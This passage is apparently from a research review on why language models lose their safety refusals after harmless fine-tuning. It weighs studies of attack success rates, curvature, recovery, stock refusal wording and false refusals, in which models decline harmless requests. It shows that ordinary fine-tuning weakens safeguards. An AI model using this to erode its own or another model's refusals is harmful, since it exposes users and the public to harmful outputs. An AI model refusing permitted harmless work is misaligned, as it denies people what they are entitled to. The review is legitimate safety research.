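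Language models can retain odd exceptions for a long time. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) inserted absurd claims into fine-tuning data, such as that mammals came from Uranus. Models could still recall some of the claims' key words 10,000 steps after the last insertion, longer than when the same words appeared in a plausible passage or a jumbled one. The parameter changes that stored a claim were almost orthogonal to those from the rest of the fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity of 0.003 (1 would mean the same direction). The claims contradicted what the model had already learned, but the later data rarely included anything to correct them. The study used only five such claims, and recalling a phrase is simpler than recognizing when to refuse.

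However, refusals may not be as separate from one another as these claims are. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds that different types of refusal correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity, but that pushing the activity along any of them has a similar effect, making the model refuse more in general. If fine-tuning reduces this general tendency to refuse, it could weaken a refusal in a context that the new data never mention.

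Researchers still disagree about whether particular harmless examples cause most of the damage. Guo and colleagues found that refusals weakened to a similar degree whether the examples were chosen at random, for gradients that conflicted most with safety, or for gradients that conflicted least. This suggests that the damage comes from something the examples share, such as teaching a habit of answering. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, scored each example in the Tülu 3 dataset by how closely its gradient matched those of unsafe responses. Removing the highest-scoring fifth before training lowered the success rate of an automated attack by up to 22 percent. The results may be compatible, because Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on very small samples, while *Follow the Gradient* used a very large dataset, where small differences between examples can add up.

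Both readings can be true if a harmful request shares some features with all requests and others only with requests in the same context. Fine-tuning on answered requests from a common context would then weaken refusals in that context through both sets of features, but rare refusals only through the features all requests share. As in the toy model, the common refusals could be lost first despite their larger margins. If the data came from a third context, it would weaken both kinds of refusal only through the features all requests share, and the rare refusals would probably be lost first.

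An experiment could separate these effects by fine-tuning copies of a model on two harmless datasets, only one of which includes answered requests from the rare context. If the model stops refusing in that context much sooner when trained on the dataset with those requests, the refusals behave like mislabelled examples from a common group. If it stops equally soon with either dataset, the likelier cause is damage to a shared mechanism. If it keeps refusing with both, the refusals behave like the rare images in CIFAR-100.

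## Refusals lost after ordinary fine-tuning

Harmless fine-tuning weakens real refusals, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They took two chat models that refused most harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fine-tuned them for one pass on Alpaca or Dolly, two general-purpose collections of instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harm. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers graded most harmful rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2 and from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on Dolly did somewhat less damage, and refusals weakened more for some categories of harm than for others.

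Qi and colleagues didn't vary the models' safety training, so their results can't show whether more refusal examples would have made the refusals last longer. Guo and colleagues varied the number of examples, so their experiment is the closest to a direct test.

### Does adding refusal examples help?

Guo and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, open chat models whose developers had already trained them to refuse. They left one version of each model as it was, trained a second on 256 extra refusal examples, and a third on about 10,000. They then fine-tuned every version on 100 or 5,000 benign examples, with five passes through the data. Their main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. The figures below are average percentages over two runs with different random seeds.

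| Model | Extra refusal examples | Before fine-tuning | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 5,000 Alpaca examples | After 100 Dolly examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 66.9 |
| Llama | 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama | About 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 64.5 |
| Qwen | None | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen | 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen | About 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 67.8 |

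Every version lost more than half of its refusals within 25 updates (five passes through 100 examples, in batches of 20). The versions with 10,000 extra refusals had received about 2,500 updates of refusal training, in addition to whatever their developers had done. Fine-tuning on 50 times as many Alpaca examples did no further damage in five of the six cases. This looks different from the slow, steady erosion in the toy model, where undoing the earlier training took hundreds of updates.

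The evidence that more examples make refusals more durable is mixed. The versions with 10,000 extra refusals had a lower attack success rate than those with 256 in all six comparisons, by an average of 11 percentage points. But the versions with 256 had a higher rate than those with none, also in all six, by an average of 7 points. Adding 10,000 refusals therefore lowered the rate by only about 4 points on average compared with adding none, and it raised the rate for Qwen after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

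It is unclear why 256 examples would leave a model more fragile. One guess is that a short burst of training on a narrow set of refusals partly replaced the more robust refusals from the developer's own training. The model would then refuse everything on the test, but by smaller margins than before. Its attack success rate would still be zero, because that rate doesn't measure margins.

Each condition also had only two runs. Elsewhere in the paper, Guo and colleagues give another set of results for Llama after 100 random Alpaca examples: 76.2, 83.0 and 63.4 percent for the three versions. These differ from the figures in the table by up to 4 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) also found surprisingly large variation in safety results after seemingly unimportant changes to the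 fine-tuning setup. The 26-point gap between 256 and 10,000 extra refusals for Llama is probably real, but the smaller gaps may not be.

Even that gap depended on which harmless examples the researchers used. When they chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the three Llama versions ended up almost level, at 52.7, 54.2 and 54.6 percent. When they ranked the examples a second way, the version with 10,000 extra refusals did worst, at 70.6 percent.

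The pattern also changed when the researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. After 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate of the Llama version without extra refusals was 2.4 percent, lower than before fine-tuning, while the versions with 256 and 10,000 extra refusals rose to 24.5 and 11.0 percent. After 5,000 examples, the rate was 44.8 percent with no extra refusals, 58.8 percent with 256 and 31.2 percent with 10,000, so the largest set now gave the lowest rate. For Qwen after 5,000 examples, the version with no extra refusals had the lowest rate, at 9.1 percent, compared with 21.2 percent with 256 and 16.7 percent with 10,000.

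None of this tests the kind of rarity that matters most here, which is how few of the refusals come from a particular context. The versions differed in the total number of refusals they had trained on, and the test used ordinary harmful requests in English rather than requests in unusual contexts. More examples also meant more updates, about 2,500 compared with about 65, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more varied refusals from that of longer training. A test of rarity would have to keep the total number of refusals and updates fixed and vary how many refusals come from one context.

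### Smaller losses on knowledge tasks

Guo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning damages everything a model has learned, in which case the loss of refusals would need no special explanation. They trained separate copies of the models on SciQ, a set of science questions, and on a set of news articles, then fine-tuned these copies on 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's accuracy on SciQ fell from 90.9 to 77.4 percent, and Qwen's fell from 96.1 to 91.4 percent. On the news articles, scores for how well the answers matched the articles fell from 46.2 to 39.8 for Llama and from 39.4 to 37.9 for Qwen.

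These losses are much smaller than the loss of refusals, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Llama scored 92.6 percent on SciQ before training on it, so it already knew the material from pretraining, whereas models learn refusals mostly in post-training. Llama also learned little from the news articles, since it already scored 44.6 before training on them. Qwen's score on the news articles is the best comparison, because it is the one case where a model clearly learned something new. That score rose by 7.3 points in training and then fell by 1.5, so Qwen kept about four fifths of the gain through the same fine-tuning that removed most of its refusals.

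The runs with 5,000 examples are harder to interpret. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing would give 25 percent, fell from 68.6 to 28.0 percent in the version without extra refusals, and to about the same level in the other two. These models had lost much of their general ability as well as their refusals, so their answers to harmful requests are not evidence about safety training in particular. Qwen kept more of its general ability, scoring about 50 percent. With LoRA, Llama still scored 65.3 percent on MMLU after 5,000 examples, yet its attack success rate had risen from 6.2 to 44.8 percent, so refusals can be lost while general knowledge stays largely intact.

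### Curvature and the final layer

Guo and colleagues explain the fragility of refusals by curvature, which measures how fast a behavior deteriorates as the parameters move away from their trained values. They estimate it from the matrix

F = average of g gᵀ

where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal and the average runs over harmful requests. If an update moves the parameters a small distance α in one of the main directions of F, the change in refusal behavior is roughly

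½ λ α²

where λ, the eigenvalue, is the curvature in that direction. A behavior can be insensitive to movement in nearly every direction and still be fragile, if λ is very large in one or two directions and later updates happen to move along them.

The curvature was more concentrated for refusals than for science questions. In the original Llama model, the strongest direction accounted for about 49 percent of the measured curvature for refusals and 27 percent for science questions. Training on 10,000 refusals lowered the highest curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it in one part of the final layer, by a factor of 11.2 for refusals but only 1.2 for science questions. The researchers conclude that refusing depends on a narrow pathway near the model's output, which harmless fine-tuning easily disturbs.

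A simpler explanation may be that the drop in curvature after safety training, and its partial return after fine-tuning, mostly reflect how confidently the model refuses. The gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the response becomes more likely, just as each further example moved the toy model less. Suppose a model can only refuse or answer, and training raises the probability of refusing from 50 to 95 percent. The gradient with respect to the margin then falls tenfold, and its square, which F uses, falls a hundredfold. Confidence alone wouldn't explain why the curvature returned only near the output, but high curvature could be a result of lost refusals as much as a cause.

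The researchers also tested where in the model the signal for answering comes to outweigh the surviving signal for refusing. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same harmful request, replaced one layer's activity in the fine-tuned model with that of the original, and measured how much of the preference for refusing returned. Copying the final layer's activity restored 96.9 percent of it.

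That figure is weak evidence of where the damage occurred, because a model computes its next word almost directly from the output of its final layer. Copying that output will carry over nearly all of the original model's preference wherever the damage is. Copying the activity of earlier layers restored less, which is more informative. If earlier layers had done all the damage, restoring their output just before the final layer would have been enough, so the last layers of the fine-tuned model must contribute to the change.

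### Hidden or erased

A behavior that fine-tuning has erased should take about as long to relearn as it first took to learn, while one that is only hidden should return quickly. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough.

They also restored some refusals without any training, by starting the model's reply with an apology such as "I'm sorry" and letting it continue. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, this lowered the attack success rate from 85.7 to 34.9 percent for the Llama version trained with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent for the version with 10,000. This is perhaps the study's best evidence that training on more refusal examples has a more lasting effect, even where the visible difference between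 the versions is modest.

Both tests have weaknesses. The second doesn't prove that the model still recognizes harm, because any language model is likely to follow an apology with a refusal. Stock refusal wording may make this even more likely. In the first test, a model might learn from ten examples to refuse much more often in general. To rule this out, researchers would need to check that the restored model still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. Guo and colleagues checked general ability instead and found that it mostly didn't decline. But in the versions with 10,000 extra refusals, restoring refusals after 5,000 Alpaca examples lowered accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions by 11 points for Llama and 13 for Qwen.

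Other evidence also suggests that fine-tuning hides safety behavior rather than erasing it. Huang, Chen and Dong found that models relearn weakened safety behavior faster than they first learned it, a comparison missing from Guo and colleagues' recovery test. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that models keep the geometric structure of their loss on harmful content whichever fine-tuning method is used, and suggests that safety behavior shifts to less influential regions of the parameter space. This preserved structure is hard to reconcile in detail with the selective change in curvature that Guo and colleagues measured, but both papers conclude that much of what safety training taught the model survives.

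Developers may therefore be able to repair a fine-tuned model with little effort, but this doesn't protect anyone who uses the model before the repair.

### Facts that return without training

In some experiments, forgotten material returns without any attempt to restore it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (October 2026) reports that a model's recall of real facts collapsed and then recovered during fine-tuning on invented people, and explains how this can happen.

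The researchers first built a small, controlled version by training a model from scratch on invented biographies, which gave facts such as a person's hometown or employer. The people were split into two groups, A and B, whose answers came from two lists with no entries in common. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Recall of the original facts about group B barely declined at first. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and later declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall declined only slowly, without the early collapse.

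The collapse comes from what all the facts have in common. A question about anyone's hometown has nearly the same wording, so the model represents all such questions partly in the same way. Early in fine-tuning, every new example pushes the model toward B's list of cities. In a simplified version of the model, the internal representation of each old fact then moves at a rate of approximately

−α × (average error signal from the new facts)

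where α is the share of the representation that all facts have in common. Every old fact receives the same push, so the differences between the facts survive, but cities on B's list now outscore those on A's. When the researchers subtracted this common shift from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

The recovery depends on normalization, a standard step that rescales the model's internal activity to a fixed size. As the common shift grows, normalization shrinks the part of that activity that identifies each fact. This does no harm while the model is still learning which list to use. Once the model has to tell the new people apart, the shift interferes, and further training reverses it, which makes the old facts readable again as a side effect.

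But the old facts don't always return. In OLMo 2 1B, they returned when the new facts were arbitrary, such as companies and cities assigned at random to invented people, but not when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. The kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful and training never reversed it. The researchers could still recover most of the old facts by removing the strongest single direction from each update to the model's weights, which shows that much of the knowledge was intact.

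The study tested only facts, but something similar may happen to refusals if harmless examples all push the model toward answering. This would explain how 25 updates could undo the effect of thousands. If the push lowered the margins of all refusals equally, rare refusals would be lost sooner only if they started with smaller margins, as they do in the toy model.

It is less certain whether refusals also recover during harmless fine-tuning, because the push toward answering might remain useful throughout, as it did for the real products. Yet Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, saw a similar rise and fall when they used LoRA to fine-tune four chat models on mathematics, science and reading questions for five epochs. The share of harmful answers generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell, ending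 close to its starting level in both 8-billion-parameter models. The researchers say they don't yet know why. One possible reason, which Qi and colleagues suggested for a similar result, is that a model trained for too long gets worse at everything, including giving harmful answers.

### The data-volume account

Ji and colleagues offer a rival explanation. They found that new data disturb a model's fit to a small dataset more than its fit to a large one. Because safety training uses far less data than pretraining, this would make refusals fragile without any special pathway.

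The researchers compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. When somebody pulls on the pair, both springs feel the same force, and the stiffer one stretches less. In the analogy, a dataset's size is its stiffness and the change in how well the model fits it is the stretch, so

(size of dataset) × (change in fit)

is about the same for every dataset.

The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the datasets are independent and that the responses within each follow a particular distribution. The researchers name these assumptions as its main limitation. The proof also analyzes a model trained on all the data combined, without regard to order, so it can't show whether behaviors are lost early because the model learned them late.

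On a simple reading, the spring rule also predicts that using 40 times as many refusals should reduce the damage to a fortieth. Guo and colleagues found nothing close to that. However, the attack success rate isn't the quantity in the theorem, and the models had already had an unknown amount of safety training. If a developer had used 100,000 safety examples, adding 10,000 would increase the total by only a tenth and should make little difference. The rule would still not explain why 256 extra examples made the results worse.

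Ji and colleagues' own experiments suggest the opposite of the spring rule. They trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained them on negative reviews. Models that had seen more positive examples started out more positive but lost that tone faster once the negative training began. The researchers call this rebound, and they also found it with safe and unsafe answers. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining, as the researchers would expect if models tend to return to their pretrained behavior.

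The rebound experiments don't show what happens when the later data are merely unrelated to the earlier data, because negative reviews directly oppose positive ones, much as correctly labelled images oppose a mislabelled one. If rebound also applied to harmless fine-tuning, adding refusal examples would be self-defeating. In Guo and colleagues' results, the change from no extra refusals to 256 looks like rebound, but the change from 256 to 10,000 mostly doesn't.

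Ten safety examples reversed the effect of 100 harmless ones, which is also hard to explain by data volume alone. If pretraining pulls a model away from refusing, restoring refusals should take more data than removing them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists the volume of pretraining data as one of several proposed causes of lost refusals. Others are that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, and that safe models occupy a limited region of parameter space, which fine-tuning can push them out of. These explanations are compatible, since a large imbalance in data could be why safety training changes so little of the model.

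### Settings, judges and benchmarks

The size of the loss also depends on how researchers fine-tune. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the damage. Careful choices of learning rate, batch size and related settings lowered the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on Dolly from 16.0 to 4.6 percent, while its answers to ordinary questions stayed about as good. They also found that safety collapses early and stays low at the learning rate Guo and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. That learning rate is probably part of the reason for the very high figures in the table above and for Llama's near-chance MMLU scores.

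Harmless datasets also differ in how much they weaken refusals. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, and measured an attack success rate of zero. With 50,000 examples, the rate was 0.2 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for a similar number of Alpaca examples. ORCA resembled an open safety dataset slightly more than the others, but the similarity was so low that the researchers doubt it explains the difference. They counted an answer as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase, which is a crude test.

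Studies of the same model and task can disagree. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially lowered the safety of Llama-3.1-8B. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used LoRA to fine-tune that model on GSM8K, and chose the version that was best at mathematics. Its share of harmful answers rose only from 5.1 to 6.9 percent. In Qwen-3-4B, that share fell from 27.0 to 8.5 percent.

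Automatic judges cause some of the confusion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. By its labels, fine-tuning Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions raised the share of harmful answers to 48.7 percent, but much of that increase occurred because the model could no longer write a proper reply. A judge that checks whether the model complied, instead of whether the answer is harmful, gives different results. For the smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions.

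The choice of test questions can reverse a conclusion. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on the SORRY-Bench benchmark but more on a set drawn from BeaverTails, another benchmark. Guo and colleagues' results also depend on the test. On their main test, the original chat models answered 6 or 7 percent of harmful requests, and versions trained on 10,000 extra refusals answered more than nine times that share after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. On StrongReject, a different set of harmful requests, the original model already answered 55 percent. Training on 10,000 refusals lowered this to 10 percent, and fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised it to 53 percent. Harmless fine-tuning therefore left the model far less safe than the released version on the main test, but only undid the extra training on StrongReject.

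## Refusals that always use the same words

A model can train on thousands of refusals and still lose most of them within a few dozen updates. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (November 2026) attributes this partly to stock wording such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that", which remains unusual for the model no matter how many refusals the safety data contain.

### How unusual a stock refusal is

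The researchers gave two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions and compared the first five words of the replies. The most common opening accounted for about 1 percent of replies to harmless instructions but more than 20 percent of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama's replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

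The paper calls a behavior an outlier mode if the responses barely depend on the request and are also unlikely under the original model. It measures the second property by perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) log P(response | request))

where n is the number of tokens in the response. A perplexity of 4 means that the model gave the tokens a typical probability of one in four.

An unlikely response should also produce a large gradient. To check this, the researchers computed one model's output-layer gradient for four different target responses, using four harmful prompts.

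| Target response | Loss | Size of gradient (norm) | Cosine similarity to the fixed refusal's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Response written for the request | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

The fixed refusal produced a gradient about as large as that of an arbitrary sentence, and eight times as large as that of a response tailored to the request. If the loss is the usual average over tokens, the model typically gave a token in the fixed refusal a probability of about 1 in 850, compared with roughly 1 in 3 for a token in the tailored response.

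Part of the eightfold gap may come from response length. Averaging gradients over many different words partly cancels them out. If the words' gradients pointed in unrelated directions, a response ten times as long would have an average gradient about a third as large, even if the model gave its words no higher probability.

### Learned early, lost early

The researchers then trained a model on a mixture of harmful and harmless instructions. For the harmful ones, they used either a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or tailored responses as the answers. Within about 100 steps, the model reproduced either fixed sentence almost perfectly, including on harmful prompts it had not trained on. Its tailored responses overlapped much less with the target text. This doesn't show that the model learned them more slowly, because a good answer can be worded in many ways.

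Language models learn stock refusals quickly but still lose them after ordinary fine-tuning, so a behavior that is lost early was not necessarily learned late. The image classifiers, by contrast, mostly kept what they had learned quickly. In the toy model, a behavior learned this early would have plenty of time to build a large margin, so its early loss would have to come from unusually strong interference.

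However, the model may have learned the wording of the refusal without fully learning when to use it. After a complete round of safety training with fixed refusals, Llama-3-8B still answered 41.9 percent of the requests in AdvBench, a separate collection of 520 harmful requests. On the StrongREJECT rubric, which scores how specific and convincing harmful answers are, it did slightly worse than the version without safety training (0.290 versus 0.261, where lower is safer). If the model had only partly learned when to refuse before the later training began, the early loss of that behavior would be less surprising.

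Two other papers help explain why training on unlikely responses might cause forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines tokens that contradict a confident prediction by the model. Fitting these tokens takes large updates, which can overwrite what the model already knows, and leaving the most extreme tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated catastrophic forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that models forget less when trained on responses they generated themselves. But both papers measured damage to older abilities, so they don't show that a behavior taught with unlikely responses is itself short-lived.

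### Responses written for the request

As a remedy, the researchers replace stock refusals with responses that explain why the particular request is harmful and point the user toward something safer. They trained three pretrained models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, taking the harmful ones from a different dataset for each model. They then fine-tuned every model on 10,000 harmless Alpaca examples.

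The table compares the tailored responses with fixed refusals and with the replies that chat versions of the same models normally give. The attack success rate here is the percentage of AdvBench requests whose answers a judge model scored at least 3 on a 1-to-5 harm scale, averaged over three runs. The last column, calculated from these rates, gives the number of safe answers after fine-tuning as a percentage of the number before.

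| Model and source of harmful requests | Safety responses | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Safe answers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Do-Not-Answer | Fixed refusals | 49.3 | 74.8 | 50 |
| | Chat model's replies | 46.5 | 63.8 | 68 |
| | Tailored | 28.8 | 58.7 | 58 |
| Mistral-7B, SORRY-Bench | Fixed refusals | 23.9 | 86.5 | 18 |
| | Chat model's replies | 18.3 | 73.2 | 33 |
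| | Tailored | 10.5 | 70.1 | 33 |
| Llama-3-8B, BeaverTails | Fixed refusals | 41.9 | 79.8 | 35 |
| | Chat model's replies | 37.7 | 68.7 | 50 |
| | Tailored | 35.1 | 60.6 | 61 |

Tailored responses gave the lowest rate of answering harmful requests in all three models, both before and after fine-tuning, but every fine-tuned model still answered more than half of them.

It is less clear that the tailored responses lasted longer, because the models trained on them also started out safer. For Qwen, the attack success rate rose by 29.9 points with tailored responses and by 25.6 points with fixed refusals. Tailored responses preserved a larger share of safe answers than fixed refusals did in every model. Compared with the chat models' ordinary replies, they preserved a larger share only for Llama, about the same share for Mistral and a smaller share for Qwen. Most of the improvement in retention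 for Qwen and Mistral therefore came from dropping the fixed wording, which didn't require specially written explanations.

The researchers also tried adding a sentence of the model's ordinary output before the safe response, and using a method meant to make safety training affect more than the first few words. These changes sometimes slowed the loss of safety, but often left the model less safe from the start. In Llama, adding the sentence to the tailored responses raised the initial rate from 35.1 to 66.0 percent. No variation ended with a lower rate than the plain tailored responses.

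The advantage was smaller in preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two responses. The researchers compared an existing set of response pairs with pairs they had selected for safety, helpfulness and closeness to the model's own way of writing. These are the attack success rates before and after the same kind of fine-tuning on Alpaca:

| Model | Existing pairs, before | Existing pairs, after | Selected pairs, before | Selected pairs, after |
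|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.1 | 75.4 | 0.2 | 71.3 |
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3 | 86.8 | 58.1 | 84.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6 | 48.5 | 3.5 | 45.8 |

Mistral went from almost no harmful answers to more than 70 percent with either set of pairs.

Fine-tuning on mathematics gave a clearer result. The researchers fine-tuned two Llama versions on GSM8K, one trained on fixed refusals and the other on tailored responses. The share of AdvBench requests that the model declined fell from 60.6 to 16.2 percent with fixed refusals, and from 67.7 to 34.2 percent with tailored responses. The tailored version kept about half of its refusals, compared with about a quarter for the fixed version, and the difference in their starting rates is too small to fully explain that gap.

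The share of safety data also mattered. The researchers kept 1,000 tailored responses but reduced the number of harmless instructions, so that safety examples made up 10, 20, 50 or 80 percent of the training data. A larger share improved safety more after later fine-tuning than before it. This fits the claim that rarely shown behaviors are lost sooner, although the models with fewer harmless examples also had less training in answering and became worse at following ordinary instructions.

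### Length, fit and likelihood

Tailored responses are longer and more varied than stock refusals, they fit the request, and the original model assigns them a higher probability. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully separated the effects of these differences.

Longer responses could matter because they give the model more text to learn from. Llama's tailored training responses averaged 117 words, so 1,000 of them contain many times as much safety text as 1,000 one-sentence refusals. The researchers found no sign that the judge simply preferred longer answers. Among the models' refusals, longer ones scored slightly worse. But this check only covers how the judge scored answers, and the extra text could still have made the training more effective.

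Fine-tuning on a fixed explanation as long as the tailored responses would help separate the effect of length from the effect of fitting the request. The gradient measurements included a fixed explanation, but the fine-tuning experiments did not. Another test would be to shuffle the tailored responses among the harmful requests, which would preserve their length and variety but not their fit. Shuffling would also make the responses less likely, since a warning about counterfeiting is an improbable answer to a question about poison.

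The evidence on likelihood is somewhat better. Within each combination of model and dataset, responses with lower perplexity were associated with a smaller increase in harm after fine-tuning (correlations between 0.49 and 0.67). Across all combinations the correlation was only 0.28, so perplexity explains about 8 percent of the variation.

The most direct test used preference training on Alpaca-7B. The researchers chose the preferred response from the same pool of safe responses, taking either the most likely one, the least likely one or a random one. Attack success rates were 14.8, 12.9 and 11.9 percent, respectively, before further fine-tuning and 58.6, 65.8 and 61.0 percent after it. The model trained on the most likely responses was the least safe before fine-tuning and the safest afterwards. This supports the idea that likely responses last longer, but the responses may also have differed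 in length and variety, and the final gap between the most and least likely was only 7 points.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) studies false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request, and separates wording from fit more carefully. Kim and Kim fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful ones. They split each safety response into a stock refusal statement and an explanation, then trained on one part or both. When trained on the statement alone, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 3 percent of AdvBench's harmful requests and Mistral-7B with 5 percent, so a stock refusal can work well at first.

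However, the models also refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Llama complied with 71 percent of such requests in the XSTest benchmark after training on explanations alone, but with only 39 percent when a stock refusal came before each explanation. Replacing the stock refusal with "Thank you for asking!" raised compliance only to 44 percent, while using 15 different refusals raised it to 55 percent. Much of the problem therefore comes from repeating the same opening, even if it isn't a refusal.

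Kim and Kim also compared explanations that named the requested action with nearly identical ones that referred only to "such a request". Llama complied with 80 percent of the harmless requests after training on the specific explanations and 66 percent after training on the generic ones. Naming the action can therefore affect compliance with harmless requests even when the explanation's length hardly changes.

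These results concern false refusals, not retention, but they suggest how stock refusals might become easy to lose. When Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to training responses for requests containing the word "shoot", Llama's compliance with harmless requests containing that word fell from 88 to 72 percent. If a refusal depends on such a word, later training on answers about shooting photographs could weaken it. Such training would have less effect on a refusal that depends on the meaning of the request.

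Training on tailored responses instead of fixed refusals doesn't reduce false refusals in every study. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* reports that Llama refused 9.6 percent of XSTest's harmless requests after training on tailored responses and 9.2 percent after training on fixed refusals. Its training data had nine harmless instructions for every harmful one, while Kim and Kim's had four. The higher proportion of harmless instructions may have kept the fixed refusals from spreading to harmless requests.

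Explaining why something is dangerous can also reveal how to do it, a risk that short refusals avoid. By one measure, 5.2 percent of answers from the Llama model trained on tailored responses contained quite specific harmful details, compared with 4.0 percent from the model trained on fixed refusals. When less specific details were also counted, the model trained on tailored responses had the lower rate, 20.8 percent compared with 23.5 percent.

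### OpenAI's safe completions

OpenAI moved away from stock refusals in 2025 for a different reason. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) focuses on requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, such as a question about the electrical current needed to ignite fireworks. A model trained either to answer fully or to refuse may give dangerous details to somebody who hides their intentions, or refuse somebody with a good reason to ask.

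Their method, introduced with GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intention. During reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and receives a score for each, the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both factors between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that clearly breaks the safety policy earns nothing, however helpful it is. A one-line refusal might have a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. If the model also explained the danger and suggested a safe alternative, its helpfulness might rise to 0.6 and the reward with it. The reward therefore discourages stock refusals without forbidding them.

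Yuan and colleagues compared two similar models, one trained with this method and the other with refusal training, using the same amount of safety training. This method made answers safer when the user's purpose was unclear, and about equally safe when the request was plainly malicious. Human reviewers judged 90 percent of its answers safe, compared with 87 percent for refusal training, and found its answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less severe.

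They did not fine-tune the models further and test them again, so the comparison doesn't show whether safe completions outlast refusals. The responses address the request and vary with it, which are features that *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* associates with better retention. But that paper calls the connection only suggestive, because its experiments used much smaller open models. OpenAI still evaluates its models on safe completions, as its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows.

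## Refusals in rarely trained languages, topics and settings

Stock wording can make refusals fragile even when the training data contain many of them. But the original worry is about rare contexts, such as a request in Khmer, a topic that the safety data barely cover, or a model that moves a robot arm instead of writing text. The claim holds in such a context only if the context is rare in safety training, the model learned to refuse there at all, and later training removes those refusals faster than others. Most studies of unusual contexts test a finished model once, which shows only whether its refusals are weak.

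### Never learned or later lost

If a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, it may never have generalized its refusals from English to Khmer, or it may have previously refused in Khmer and forgotten that behavior during further training. Telling the two apart requires testing the model in Khmer before and after the further training.

Even with both tests, the result depends on how researchers measure the loss. In this invented example, fine-tuning lowers the refusal rate by 22 points in both a common and a rare context:

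| Context | Refused before | Refused after | Share of refusals kept | Growth in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 88% | 66% | 75% | 2.8 times (12% to 34%) |
| Rare | 44% | 22% | 50% | 1.4 times (56% to 78%) |

Refusal rates fell by the same number of percentage points in the rare and common contexts. The rare context kept a smaller share of its original refusals, while harmful answers grew proportionally more in the common one. The share kept is closest to what the claim means by forgetting, because it excludes requests that the model never refused.

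### Languages with little text

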